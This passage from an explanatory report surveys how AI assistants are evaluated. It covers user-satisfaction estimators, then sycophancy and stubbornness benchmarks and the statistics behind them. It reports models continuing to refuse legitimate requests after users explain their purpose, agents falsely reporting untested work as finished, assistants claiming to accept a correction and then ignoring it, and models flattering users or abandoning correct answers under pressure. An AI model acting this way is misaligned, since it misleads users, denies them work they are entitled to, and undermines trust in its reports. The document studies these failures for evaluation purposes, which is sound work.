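P(A) is the share of values that match the key, and P(E) is the share that would match by chance. If 79.5 percent match and 7.9 percent would match by chance, κ is 0.78.

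Users fill in a survey after each conversation, and a linear regression finds the weights that best predict their ratings from success and costs. The designer therefore doesn't have to decide how to weigh a correct answer against wasted time.

Walker and colleagues illustrate this with made-up data on two train-timetable agents, each with eight users. Agent A asks callers to confirm every detail. Agent B includes what it has understood in its next question, so callers object only if it has misunderstood.

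| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Task success (κ) | 0.83 | 0.66 |
| Utterances spent on repairs | 27.0 | 10.1 |
| Satisfaction, from 1 to 6 | 2.0 | 3.5 |

The regression gives success a weight of 0.40 and repairs a weight of 0.78. The total number of utterances drops out because it rises and falls with the number of repairs. Agent A's success is 0.24 standard deviations above the average for both agents, and its repairs are 0.69 above, so its performance is:

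0.40 × 0.24 − 0.78 × 0.69 = −0.44

Agent B scores +0.44. The agent that more often found the right train scores lower because its callers had to work harder. The data are made up, so they can't show that callers really weigh effort this heavily, but the example shows that the formula weights each part according to users' ratings. It therefore won't penalise a fault that users don't mind or don't notice.

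Once testers have the weights, they can predict satisfaction without further surveys. Walker and colleagues warned against applying the weights to other agents or tasks, and their caution was justified. In *A closer look at quality judgments of spoken dialog systems* (2009), Engelbrecht, Hartard and colleagues reported that nobody had yet found a common model for different systems and users.

PARADISE measures task success objectively, because the tester has the answer key. *An Application of Reinforcement Learning to Dialogue Strategy Selection* (2011), a later study of a telephone system for reading email, instead asks users whether they completed the task, because earlier results had shown that perceived success predicted satisfaction better. This makes sense for predicting satisfaction, but it counts a task as a success when the user wrongly believes it is finished, which is the belief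 that overclaiming produces.

### Ratings from people outside the conversation

Asking users for ratings during a conversation interrupts them. Schmitt and Ultes therefore had experts rate each exchange afterwards and called the median score Interaction Quality. Ultes, Platero Sánchez and colleagues describe it as "a more objective version of user satisfaction". In a study with 38 users of a spoken dialogue system, the experts' ratings had a correlation of 0.66 with the users' own.

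Experts can evidently infer much of what users feel, at least when a system's typical faults, such as mishearing a bus stop, are obvious to anyone following the conversation. Observers did much worse with the clothes shoppers that Meshi and colleagues studied.

The most widely used training data for satisfaction estimators also come from observers. *Simulating User Satisfaction for the Evaluation of Task-oriented Dialogue Systems* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) introduced USS, a set of 6,800 conversations from online shops, booking services and film recommendation. Forty annotators rated the user's satisfaction at every turn and for each conversation as a whole. They rated each turn before seeing the user's reply, so they couldn't base the rating on whether that reply was a complaint.

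The five-point scale describes what the system did:

| Rating | What the system did |
|---|---|
| 1 | Failed to understand and fulfil the request |
| 2 | Understood the request but did not satisfy it in any way |
| 3 | Satisfied it partly, or explained how to get it done |
| 4 | Satisfied it, but with unrequested information or extra turns |
| 5 | Satisfied it completely and efficiently |

These definitions make the annotators more consistent, but they can also penalize clarification and reward overclaiming. An assistant that asks the Berlin manager for her time zone before fixing the export takes an extra turn, so on a literal reading it can earn at most a 4 for the fix. An assistant that guesses the right zone can earn a 5. One that guesses wrong and reports success may also earn a 5, because an annotator who has only the transcript can't check the spreadsheet.

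About 83 percent of the turn ratings in USS are 3, and fewer than 9 percent are 1 or 2, even though Sun and colleagues kept only conversations in which a program detected negative emotion. Either most turns in these conversations are unremarkable, or annotators choose the middle rating when they aren't sure.

Before collecting the data, Sun and colleagues asked 12 experts to annotate a smaller sample from a Chinese online shop and explain their ratings. Strong dissatisfaction came mainly from the system misunderstanding what the user needed (36 percent) or giving an answer the user didn't accept (43 percent). When the system misunderstood, 64 percent of users explained further, 17 percent asked for a human agent and 10 percent left. Because most of these users kept talking, a long conversation is often not a sign of interest.

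A single rating also combines several judgements. *Understanding User Satisfaction with Task-oriented Dialogue Systems* (Siro, Aliannejadi and de Rijke, 2022) separated them in 40 film-recommendation conversations. Five crowdworkers rated each conversation overall and on particular aspects. The table shows how closely each conversation-level aspect correlated with the overall rating.

| Aspect | What the workers judged | Correlation |
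|---|---|---|
| Interest arousal | Whether the system made an unfamiliar film attractive | 0.83 |
| Task completion | Whether the user finally accepted a suggestion | 0.83 |
| Understanding | Whether the system understood the request | 0.79 |
| Efficiency | Whether a good suggestion came within three exchanges | 0.57 |

Task completion alone accounted for 69 percent of the variation in overall ratings. Adding the other aspects, including two that workers rated turn by turn, raised this to 84 percent. Since the same workers gave all the ratings, some of the agreement is probably a halo effect.

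Siro and colleagues also found that a successful suggestion in the last turn affected the overall rating more than anything earlier. Workers rated 64 percent of the inefficient conversations as satisfactory, and explained in their comments that they forgave the extra turns if the user got a suggestion in the end. A coding assistant also uses the last turn to report what it has done, so a confident but false report could improve the rating most there. Users of coding assistants may not give the ending the same weight, because these workers were judging other people's conversations about films.

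### Rubrics written by language models

Estimators built on language models can look for patterns that no designer listed in advance. *Interpretable User Satisfaction Estimation for Conversational Systems with Large Language Models* (Lin, Neville and colleagues, 2024) describes one such method, SPUR. It starts from conversations that users rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. For each one, GPT-4 writes up to three reasons, grounded in the conversation, why the user was satisfied or dissatisfied. GPT-4 then condenses all the reasons into ten signs of satisfaction and ten of dissatisfaction.

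To score a new conversation, GPT-4 labels each sign as present or absent. It rates the likely effect of each present sign on the user from 1 to 10, and absent signs score 0.

satisfaction = sum of scores for satisfaction signs − sum of scores for dissatisfaction signs

Lin and colleagues tested SPUR on conversations from Microsoft's Bing Copilot, using only about 400 of 50,000 as training examples. SPUR reached an F1 score of 75.4, compared with 68.3 when GPT-4 judged satisfaction without a rubric. A simple regression on numerical representations of the text scored almost as high as SPUR, at 73.3, so the rubric's main advantage is that people can read it.

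The satisfaction measure could miss some failures because GPT-4 has instructions to judge the user's messages and to use the assistant's replies only as context. "Suggestion Acceptance", where the user follows the assistant's advice without challenging it, counts towards satisfaction. So does "Correction", where the user politely corrects the assistant. "Errors" counts against the assistant only if the user points out a mistake and the assistant neither acknowledges it nor apologizes.

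Suppose the Berlin manager politely corrects the assistant twice, repeating herself the second time, and then thanks it for the supposed fix. GPT-4 might give 8 points for gratitude and 5 for the polite corrections, and subtract 6 for the repetition. The session would end at +7 even though the dates are still wrong. The sign for errors might not apply, because the assistant thanked her for the first correction.

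All twenty of these signs were significantly related to Copilot users' thumbs ratings, so the rubric is probably a fair description of satisfaction. It would detect stubbornness poorly, though, because a patient user and a courteous assistant can hide it.

Rubrics also depend on the service. When Lin and colleagues replaced the Copilot rubric with one learned from each dataset, F1 improved by 9 to 21 percent on three other datasets. The rubric for a set of booking conversations includes "False Confirmation", meaning that the assistant misled the user with a confirmation that turned out to be false. An estimator can therefore penalise overclaiming, but only if the user discovers the truth before the conversation ends.

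Later rubrics make different choices. *BoRP* (2026) gives its highest score for user acceptance to explicit praise, such as calling the answer awesome. *ConDABench* (2025), which tests assistants for data analysis, counts it as a sign of a good conversation when the assistant asks for clarification, and also when it either provides a solution, "irrespective of whether it is correct or not", or admits that it has none. This rubric encourages clarifying questions and honest admissions of failure, but it gives a wrong analysis the same credit as a right one.

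### Recognising dissatisfied users

An estimator can look accurate just because most users are satisfied. *CAUSE* (Abolghasemi, Ren and colleagues, 2024) tested what happens when dissatisfaction is common. It used two of the collections in USS, counting ratings of 1 and 2 as dissatisfied and all others as satisfied. In the booking conversations, only 40 of the 851 test examples were dissatisfied.

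GPT-4 then rewrote the last system reply in each example to reverse the user's likely reaction. For instance, it might replace a reply that completed a booking with one that missed the request. Human annotators checked the results, and the researchers kept 543 examples, 524 of them with dissatisfied users. The table shows the percentage that each estimator labelled correctly.

| Estimator | Original | Rewritten | Both together |
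|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, fine-tuned | 95.3 | 3.5 | 59.5 |
| ASAP, fine-tuned | 95.0 | 4.2 | 59.6 |
| Zephyr 7B, prompted | 73.8 | 89.0 | 79.7 |
| Mistral 7B, prompted | 80.1 | 82.3 | 81.0 |

BERT, a small language model that the researchers trained on the satisfaction labels, had answered "satisfied" every time. Its scores are exactly what that answer would produce: 811 correct out of 851 on the original test and 19 out of 543 on the rewritten one. Repeating the dissatisfied training examples 20 times raised its accuracy on the rewritten test to only 12.3 percent. The two prompted models had a few labelled examples in their instructions and no further training, so they were less likely to reproduce the imbalance in the training labels.

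Abolghasemi and colleagues conclude that prompted models are more robust, and the comparison supports this. But the models were much worse at recognising dissatisfaction in the original conversations than in the rewritten ones. The accuracy and recall figures imply that Zephyr caught 465 of the 524 rewritten cases but only 15 of the 40 original ones, while Mistral caught 429 and 12. The failures GPT-4 wrote were probably easier to spot than those in the original conversations.

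More recent models still have difficulty estimating user satisfaction. *Personalized Turn-Level User Conversation Satisfaction Benchmark* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) uses ratings from 90 people who planned meals, trips, gifts or courses of study with an assistant in Chinese and rated its replies from 1 to 5. Scores from several ordinary LLM judges, all based on Qwen3-8B, correlated with these ratings at only 0.13 to 0.21.

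The correlation rose to 0.36 when Wang and colleagues gave the judge model a summary of the user's ratings in other kinds of task, including what separated a 3 from a 4 for that user, and adjusted the model's scores to the user's usual range. In a smaller test with 20 users, the same method reached 0.42 with GPT-5.4-mini.

Much of the improvement may come from learning how generously each user rates. A baseline that reused the closest of the user's earlier ratings, without judging the new reply, reached 0.33. But it was much worse at finding turns that left the user dissatisfied, with an F1 score of 0.24 compared with 0.37 for the full method. Even with the full method, a tester would miss many dissatisfied turns and get many false alarms.

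### Satisfied users and helped users

Even if an estimator predicted every user rating perfectly, a tester would still have to show that higher ratings mean more help. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, within days of its release because the updated model flattered users and endorsed doubtful ideas. OpenAI later said that it had added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, and that this might have weakened the main reward, which had kept flattery in check. Small trials with users had looked favourable and didn't reveal the problem, although some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI had changed several things at once, so the episode can't show how much of the flattery came from the click-based reward.

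Experiments give clearer evidence that people like flattering answers. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), Cheng and colleagues had people discuss personal conflicts with assistants that either took their side or did not. People rated the flattering answers as better and were more willing to use that assistant again. They also became more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. Someone who had asked for honest advice was worse served by the answer they preferred, though one could argue that they got the support they wanted.

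Users can also misjudge practical benefits. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, ran a trial in early 2025 with 16 experienced developers working on their own open-source projects. It randomly decided for each of 246 tasks whether they could use AI. Afterwards the developers estimated that AI had made them about 20 percent faster, but they had taken 19 percent longer when they were allowed to use it.

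METR's later data suggested that newer tools did speed developers up, but by then many developers were reluctant to do tasks without AI, which made the comparison unreliable. The original result is therefore weak evidence about the tools people use now, but it remains good evidence that a person can use an assistant for hours and be wrong about whether it saved time. People experience time directly, so they may be even less reliable at judging faults they would have to look for.

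Chen, Malhotra and colleagues (2025) made the most extensive comparison between satisfaction and benchmark scores in *How can we assess human-agent interactions?*. They studied more than 36,000 sessions in which about 15,000 people used the coding agent OpenHands for their own work. Each time the agent stopped, the interface prompted the user for a rating of up to five stars, but users gave one in only about 5 percent of sessions.

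Their method, PULSE, uses the unrated sessions too. A model learns to predict ratings from features such as the tone of the user's messages and whether the user saved the code to a shared repository. For each version of the agent, PULSE then adjusts the average rating:

estimate = average rating + λ × (average prediction for unrated sessions − average prediction for rated sessions)

The factor λ depends on how well the model predicts ratings. For example, if people gave an average of 4.1 stars and the model predicted an average of 4.0 for rated sessions and 3.8 for unrated ones, a λ of 0.5 would give an estimate of 4.0. The model's predictions had a correlation of only 0.29 with real ratings, compared with 0.14 to 0.23 for LLM judges that read the whole session. Even so, the extra data narrowed the confidence intervals by about 40 percent.

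The correction assumes that rated and unrated sessions come from the same population. Chen and colleagues found mostly small differences between them, but users who gave ratings had sent more messages. If users who didn't give ratings were unhappy for reasons that the model's features don't capture, the estimate would miss their dissatisfaction.

Users preferred Claude Sonnet 4 to the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet by 6 percent and to GPT-5 by 8 percent. Chen and colleagues then grouped the sessions into seven task types and compared the rating differences with differences on a related benchmark.

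| Kind of task | GPT-5's lead in ratings | GPT-5's lead on the benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Fixing automated checks | 24.1 | 28.9 |
| Fixing issues in existing code | 7.5 | 1.8 |
| Testing code | 4.0 | 21.8 |
| Administrative work | −4.6 | −0.8 |
| Fixing vaguely described issues | −6.1 | 15.8 |
| Research | −7.8 | 14.6 |
| Writing programs from scratch | −17.9 | 19.0 |

The figures are percentages, and a minus sign means that Claude Sonnet 4 did better. GPT-5 led on six of the seven benchmarks, but users preferred Claude Sonnet 4 for four of the seven kinds of task. Benchmark results and user preferences differed most for programs written from scratch, where the user often has to work out the requirements along the way.

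Chen and colleagues report a weak negative correlation between benchmark scores and users' ratings, giving it as −0.18 in one place and −0.11 in another, but the seven pairs of figures in the table give a correlation of about +0.30. None of these values is reliably different from zero, because there are only seven pairs and some comparisons rest on as few as 35 ratings. For the two Claude models, the reported correlation was 0.66. The benchmarks can't replace users' ratings, but the evidence doesn't show that users dislike agents that score well.

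### Friction that task success misses

The disagreement between ratings and benchmarks may mean that users are poor judges of code. It may also mean that the benchmarks leave out something important, since most of them give the agent a complete task and no user to interact with. An agent that produces the right program after an hour of corrections has helped its user less than one that produces it at once. Satisfaction is then part of helpfulness, and a measure that ignores it is incomplete.

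PULSE offers some support for this view. Chen and colleagues read 20 sessions with low ratings and found concrete problems behind the irritation, such as repeated test failures and missing software. Users had spent several turns trying to recover and had grown more frustrated. Sessions with GPT-5 also had 32 percent fewer user messages and 16 percent fewer pushes of the agent's code to a shared repository. Together with the lower ratings, these drops suggest that people gave up sooner, although fewer messages alone could mean that the agent needed less help.

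Across all rated sessions, satisfaction correlated only weakly (0.12) with pushing code to a shared repository. A developer may keep mediocre code because a deadline is near, or be pleased with a session that was only meant to explore an idea. Low ratings are more reliable evidence that something went wrong than high ratings are that the work was good.

### Which failures users can notice

Users can usually notice stubbornness, because they can see the assistant ignoring their correction. The Berlin manager has ruled out the template, so a third edit to it should lower her rating. But a mistaken user may be just as annoyed when the assistant rightly refuses to give in. The experiments on flattery suggest that such a user would prefer an assistant that agreed. A tester who relied on satisfaction alone could therefore penalise justified persistence along with stubbornness and reward assistants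 for yielding to everyone.

Users notice only some clarification failures. A needless question annoys the user straight away, but a missing question does harm only later, and only if the assistant guesses wrong. Even then, the manager may blame the wrong dates on poor programming, since she has no reason to know that a question about time zones would have prevented them. Satisfaction scores are therefore likely to reflect the burden of answering questions more fully than the benefit, which would favour assistants that ask too few.

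Overclaiming stays hidden until someone checks the work, and until then a false report may even raise the rating. For example, in Chen and colleagues' sample screen of the PULSE interface, the agent has just announced that it has thoroughly tested everything and that the system is ready for production. The request for a rating appears directly below, before the user has had time to check.

One remedy is to record satisfaction twice, once when the agent delivers its work and again after verification. *PersonaCUABench* (2026), a test of agents that carry out computer tasks for simulated users, does this. For tasks that change something on a website, human annotators also gave a second rating after seeing the saved changes. On delivery, the two annotators were within one point of the simulated user's rating in 78 and 80 percent of cases. After verification, this fell to 65 percent. The 65 percent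 figure covers fewer cases and a different mix of tasks, so verification may not have caused the drop.

A large fall between the two ratings would be a useful sign that the agent's report had misled the user. But someone has to inspect the work before the second rating, and that inspection already shows whether the report was false. The second rating adds information about how much the falsehood mattered to the user.

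## Stubbornness: telling it from justified persistence

Satisfaction scores can't distinguish a stubborn assistant from one that is right to persist, so a tester has to know whether the user gave the assistant good reason to change course.

### What counts as good reason

The Berlin manager gave the assistant good reason to look beyond the template when she reported wrong dates in the raw export file, which the system writes before it uses the template. But suppose she had opened last week's file by accident, and the template was at fault. The assistant couldn't have known this, so it would still have been right to look elsewhere. A scorer who knows only the true cause would wrongly count that as giving in to her. Most tests still score against the true cause, because the tester can establish it in advance.

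She might also be right but give no reason. If she writes only "still wrong", that is good evidence that the dates are wrong, because she can see them. If she writes only "it isn't the template", she may be guessing, so the assistant should check, and it would be stubborn to carry on without doing so.

A user doesn't have to justify what she wants. If she says halfway through that a foreign partner needs the times in UTC, the assistant would be stubborn to keep using Berlin time, even though using it earlier was not a mistake. A tester should count such changes of goal separately, since there is no error to correct.

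An assistant can also keep failing without being stubborn. If it leaves the template alone and finds the export code but picks the wrong time zone, it has accepted the correction and made a mistake in the fix. To check for inability, the tester can give the assistant the same facts at the start of a new session. If it fails there too, it probably can't do the task. To check for forgetting, the tester can rerun the session with a reminder just before the point where the assistant went back to the template. If the assistant now leaves the template alone, it had probably lost track of the correction.

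The opposite failure, giving way to a mistaken user, is a form of sycophancy and needs the same checks. *TrussTutor-Bench* (2026) gives language models a student's correct solution to an engineering problem, along with the student's claim that it is wrong. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash confirmed the correct work only 56.5 percent of the time. Some of those failures may involve problems the model couldn't solve anyway, so the clearest cases of giving way are those where it had solved the same problem without pressure.

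### Two rates instead of one

Since an assistant can err in either direction, the tester needs two numbers:

acceptance of correct corrections = correct corrections accepted ÷ all correct corrections

acceptance of mistaken corrections = mistaken corrections accepted ÷ all mistaken corrections

Here are two invented assistants, with rates in percent.

| | Assistant A | Assistant B |
|---|---|---|
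| Accepts correct corrections | 90 | 70 |
| Accepts mistaken corrections | 60 | 20 |
| Difference | 30 | 50 |

The difference measures how much the assistant's response depends on whether the user is right. It is zero for a program that accepts everything and for one that accepts nothing.

If a simulated user pushes back only when it is right, the test measures only the first row. A then looks like the better listener, and a program that agreed with everything would outscore both. Simulated users that work from a list of the true requirements come close to behaving this way, since they object mostly when the work falls short.

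Which assistant is more useful depends on how often its users are right. If a share *q* of their corrections is correct, the share that the assistant handles properly is:

*q* × (acceptance of correct corrections) + (1 − *q*) × (1 − acceptance of mistaken corrections)

This gives 0.4 + 0.5*q* for A and 0.8 − 0.1*q* for B. The two are equal when *q* is two thirds, so A does better with users who are right more often than that. If giving way to a mistaken user does three times as much harm as resisting a correct one, the threshold rises to six sevenths. The tester should report both rates so that people can repeat this calculation for their own users.

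Many studies instead report a flip rate, which is how often a model changes its answer after pushback. Huang and Zhang (2026) object in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* that this measure doesn't distinguish accepting a valid correction from giving in to a mistaken one. If half of the pushback is right, an assistant that accepts all of the correct pushback and none of the mistaken pushback has a flip rate of 50 percent, and so does one that decides by coin toss. Some models also change their answers without any pushback, so Huang and Zhang replay each conversation without the user's objection and subtract the flip rate they get from the original one.

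Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, measured how well four small open models kept right answers and corrected wrong ones. When a model had answered correctly, the user suggested a wrong answer and asked whether the model was sure. When it had answered wrongly, it received a reference note with evidence for the right answer. A third condition added "I think" to the start of the same note to present it as the user's own claim. The table gives average percentages across four sets of questions.

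| Model | Gave up a right answer | Corrected a wrong one, reference note | Corrected a wrong one, user's claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 70.5 | 60.7 | 53.9 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 73.6 | 64.1 | 55.6 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 49.9 | 59.8 | 44.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 17.1 | 53.7 | 40.0 |

The two Llama models gave up right answers more often than they corrected wrong ones. The questions they first got wrong were probably harder, so this doesn't mean they preferred bad corrections to good ones. The last column is more relevant to stubbornness. It shows that all four models gave the same evidence less weight when it seemed to come from the user.

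Ma and colleagues also show why developers need both rates. They trained Llama-3.1-8B to keep its right answers under pressure, and it gave them up 33 points less often on a set of fact-checking questions. But it also corrected its wrong answers about 50 points less often, even when given evidence. In a test with only mistaken users, this would have looked like a clear improvement.

In *Suppressing Pressure, Amplifying Evidence*, He, Xu and colleagues (2026) combined pressure and evidence in one message, in which the user insists on a wrong answer and a passage supports a different answer. Qwen3.5-9B followed the passage in 44.0 percent of cases and the user in 22.5 percent. In most of the remaining cases it presumably kept its original answer, which He and colleagues call stubbornness. However, they had altered the passages to support false answers, so a model that kept the true answer counted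 as stubborn. Their score therefore measures whether a model follows the passage it is given, which is reasonable for some tasks but different from responding to good reasons.

### Corrections that go unused

Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback Friction*, tested how well models use corrections that are nearly always right. Five models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, answered questions in mathematics, science and general knowledge. After each wrong answer, GPT-4.1 mini explained the mistake without revealing the solution, and the model tried again for up to ten rounds. GPT-4.1 mini had the correct answer and, for some tasks, all the steps leading to it.

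The models typically improved for two to four rounds and then levelled off below the accuracy they would have reached by using all the sound feedback. On AIME, a set of competition maths problems, even the best models remained 15 to 25 percent below that level. Another model, o4-mini, then classified the problems that two versions of Claude 3.7 never solved. It labelled 63 to 100 percent of them, depending on the task and version, as "feedback resistance", and most of the rest as poor feedback. Human annotators agreed with 96 percent of a sample of its labels.

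The label covers any failure to use clear and accurate feedback, so it includes inability as well as stubbornness. For example, even after ten rounds, no model got more than 20 percent right on a task that applied the rules of base-16 multiplication to ordinary numbers, probably because the models couldn't do the arithmetic.

Multiple-choice questions provide better evidence of stubbornness, because models often repeated the same one or two options after being told those options were wrong. Jiang and colleagues had two Llama models generate 25 answers at a time and discarded those already tried. Accuracy improved but still fell short of the target, so repeating rejected answers explains only some of the failures. The models' confidence in their first answers did not predict how well they used feedback.

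Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism*, isolated the effect of having already given an answer. Gemma 3 12B chose between two possible latitudes for a city. It then received advice from a fictitious second model with a stated accuracy between 50 and 100 percent, which the researchers could make agree, disagree or offer no answer. They left Gemma's first answer visible in half of the conditions and blanked it out in the rest.

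When the adviser disagreed, Gemma changed its answer 85.0 percent of the time if its first answer was hidden, but only 39.2 percent if it was visible. Across all types of advice, the figures were 32.5 and 13.1 percent. Showing Gemma its earlier answer made it much less likely to change that answer, even though this added no new evidence about the city.

Gemma also overreacted to disagreement. If it has confidence *c* in its answer and an adviser with accuracy *r* picks the other option, probability theory gives the confidence it should have afterwards:

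new confidence = *c*(1 − *r*) ÷ [*c*(1 − *r*) + (1 − *c*)*r*]

If a model has 0.80 confidence in its answer and an adviser who is right 70 percent of the time disagrees, its confidence should fall to 0.63, so it should keep its answer. When Gemma's first answer was hidden, opposing advice moved its confidence 2.6 times as far as it should have, on average. In this example, that would lower its confidence to about 0.37, and it would switch. Supporting advice moved Gemma's confidence by almost exactly the right amount.

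When Gemma's earlier answer was hidden from it and its confidence in that answer was below about 0.77, it usually changed the answer even if the opposing adviser was only 50 percent accurate, which is no better than guessing on a two-way choice. The same model can therefore be too attached to its own answer and too easily swayed by criticism. Which tendency appears in a test depends partly on whether the conversation includes the model's earlier answer, as real conversations normally do. The experiment used simple factual questions, so it can't show how the two tendencies combine when an assistant has spent an hour editing files.

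### Pressure from mistaken users

Other tests deliberately make the user wrong. *Measuring Sycophancy of Language Models in Multi-turn Dialogues* (2025) introduced SYCON-Bench, a set of 500 conversations of five turns each. It records the turn at which a model first abandons its position and how many times it changes sides. In the debate conversations, the user repeats the same general disagreement, so the model never gets a new reason to change.

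This scoring makes sense only while the user offers nothing new. In *FIGS*, Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues (2026) applied it to 55 conversations in which the user brings new evidence partway through. The scoring recorded a change of side in 25 of them, but the paper's LLM judge found nothing wrong with 14 of those changes, in which the assistant had revised its view because of the evidence.

*SPINE* (Tang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) replaces the fixed script with a simulated user that argues for up to 25 turns. Claude Sonnet 5 plays a person who is sure of something false, such as that traffic lights detect cars with weight sensors in the road. The simulated user can choose from 24 tactics, but must offer a new argument each turn and never concede. An LLM judge scores each of the tested model's replies from 4 (firmly correct) to 0 (asserts the false claim as a general truth), and a score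 of 0 counts as a collapse. The table shows the percentage of conversations that had collapsed after 5 and 25 turns, with 100 questions of each kind.

| Model | False facts, 5 turns | False facts, 25 turns | Stereotypes, 5 turns | Stereotypes, 25 turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 51 | 97 | 41 | 62 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 50 | 92 | 30 | 55 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 42 | 74 | 9 | 21 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 25 | 65 | 0 | 20 |

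The rates for false facts include a few cases (2 to 8 percent) in which the model never gave the correct answer. In most of the others, the model gave up a correct answer. Tang, Wei and colleagues examined the reasoning that some models write before they reply, and found that it still contained the correct position in 50 to 89 percent of the collapses they analysed.

The simulated user's arguments strongly affected whether the model held its position. DeepSeek V4 Pro collapsed by turn 5 in 20 percent of conversations when the simulated user followed SYCON-Bench's fixed scripts, and in 50 percent when it could adapt. The model's position weakened after 44 percent of emotional appeals and about 20 percent of appeals to logic. But the simulated user chose its own tactics, so it may have turned to emotional appeals when the model was already wavering.

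SPINE measures only acceptance of mistaken corrections, so a completely unresponsive model scores well. Olmo3-7b-Base collapsed in only 8 percent of the stereotype conversations, but it often repeated the same reply whatever the user wrote, so Tang, Wei and colleagues left it out of their later analyses. A more capable assistant that politely ignored its users would be harder to detect.

### When the assistant has misjudged the user

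Sometimes the assistant's wrong assumption is about the user. *Useless but Safe?* (Zheng, Morgan and colleagues, 2026) introduced CarryOnBench, which starts from 398 requests that look harmful but have an innocent purpose. One user asks how to impersonate a public figure on social media and later explains that it's for a marketing course. A refusal may be reasonable at first, but it becomes stubborn if the assistant keeps suspecting the user after a good explanation.

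The researchers fixed the sequence of the simulated user's moves in advance, and Gemini 3 Flash put each move into words. The moves could include explaining the purpose, asking again or just objecting. The researchers tested 14 models in 5,970 conversations. For each request, a checklist of about 18 items described the harmless information the user needed, and an LLM judge counted how many items the assistant supplied.

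The first replies supplied between 11 and 38 percent of the items, depending on the model. By the end of conversations in which the user explained the purpose, the models had supplied 37 to 75 percent. Longer conversations give an assistant more chances to supply information, so the fairer comparison is with conversations of similar length in which the user never explained the purpose. In those, the models supplied 15 to 50 percent. GPT-5.4, for example, supplied 65 percent with explanations and 43 percent without.

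Models supplied 16 percentage points more help than their average when replying to an explanation, and 7 points less when replying to a bare objection. This is roughly what one would want from an assistant that responds to reasons rather than insistence. However, the user's moves did not depend on the assistant's replies, so some objections may have come after the assistant had already started to help.

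Zheng and colleagues use "utility lock-in" for a model's failure to update, except rarely, when the user explains. Their example is DeepSeek-V3.1, but it rose from 29.6 percent to 66.3 percent, so it had clearly revised its view of the user. It reached only slightly more, 67.6 percent, when the first message stated the purpose. Llama-4-Maverick is a better candidate because it reached only 37 percent, though it did no better when it was given the purpose at the start.

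All of these users were honest, so an assistant that believed every cover story would recover well on CarryOnBench. This is the opposite gap from SPINE's. CarryOnBench does score harmfulness, which rose by 0.6 to 2.4 points on a five-point scale when users explained themselves. To measure the second rate, it would also need users who gave the same explanations dishonestly, and some clue that an attentive assistant could use to tell them from the honest ones.

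### Results for models of late 2026

FIGS tests whether newer models hold a supported position when the user merely insists and revise it when the user brings good evidence or reasoning. A simulated user sends five messages about everyday matters such as work or family, and an LLM judge checks the conversation against a list of rules that includes these two. Pulipaka and colleagues tested eight models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1.

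On average, the models broke the first rule in 33 percent of the 390 conversations designed to test for sycophancy, and they never broke the second. When instructed to put accuracy first, the models broke the first rule in 5 percent of conversations and still never broke the second. They became worse at acknowledging users' feelings but showed no sign of ignoring evidence.

This is weak evidence that current models have stopped being stubborn, because the test gave them few chances to be. When Pulipaka and colleagues ran the 55 evidence conversations with GPT-5.6-Luna, its first answer was often already correct, so the new evidence gave it nothing to revise and the occasion premise failed. The conversations also involved no files or tools, so they provide little evidence about an agent that keeps editing the wrong template.

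Huang and Zhang tested eleven models, including GPT-6 Astra, with eight objections to their judgements of 240 moral situations. Some objections stated the opposite view, while others questioned the answer without giving a view. The two kinds of objection produced almost unrelated rankings of ten of the models, with an average correlation of −0.01. Compared with no pushback, GPT-5 mini changed its verdict 38 percentage points more often when the user stated an opposing view fairly confidently, but only 5 points more often after a mild challenge. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the increases were 13 and 22 points.

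A tester could therefore reverse the ranking of two assistants just by changing how the simulated user objects, which would refute the stability premise. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) points out that earlier sycophancy benchmarks each keep the content of the pushback fixed, so they don't test whether it matters. Claude Opus 5 hardly changed its verdicts under pushback, even where its answers varied from one attempt to the next. The moral situations in the test have no agreed answers, so this result can't show whether the model was firm or stubborn.

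### Scripted pushback and real pushback

Scripted pushback guarantees that every assistant faces objections, but it doesn't make those objections equally hard for each assistant to accept. If the simulated user corrects only the assistant's own mistakes, a strong assistant is corrected mainly on difficult problems, where it may be unable to fix the mistake. Planting the same mistake in every conversation avoids this problem. But then the assistant has to abandon an answer it never gave, and Huang and Zhang found that the wording of a planted answer affects how firmly a model sticks to it.

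The timing, tone and persistence of the objections may also be unrealistic. SPINE's user challenges every reply and never gives up, whereas most people would stop arguing about traffic lights long before the twenty-fifth turn. This probably exaggerates how often assistants give way in practice. Ordinary prompted simulators often react mildly to errors or go along with them, which hides stubbornness because the assistant isn't pressed to change its answer. Testers can vary the number of objections and report both rates after each one, so that readers can find the rates for the point where their own users would stop.

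Stubbornness is harder to detect when the assistant does practical work, because it can say it accepts a correction and then ignore it. The Berlin assistant thanked the manager and then edited the template again. A judge that reads only the reply might count the correction as accepted, so the tester should score what the assistant does next. Most of the experiments above score only the model's answers, and none of them had real people argue with the assistants. They show that models often give in when they are right and hold firm when they are wrong, but not how often this happens when a real person is trying to fix a bug.

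## Clarification failure: when an assistant should have asked

A well-timed question can save the user from correcting the assistant later. But questions also take the user's time, so a tester has to work out when asking was worth it. Psychologists studied this trade-off in conversations between people long before language models existed.

### Understanding well enough

Grounding is the process by which people in a conversation establish that they have understood each other. According to Clark and Brennan (1991), in *Grounding in Communication*, people stop when both believe that the listener has understood well enough for the purpose at hand, even if not perfectly. In British calls to directory enquiries, for example, over 70 percent of customers repeated the telephone number back to the operator, because a nearly correct number is useless. Casual gossip requires less precision, so a listener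 can just say "uh huh."

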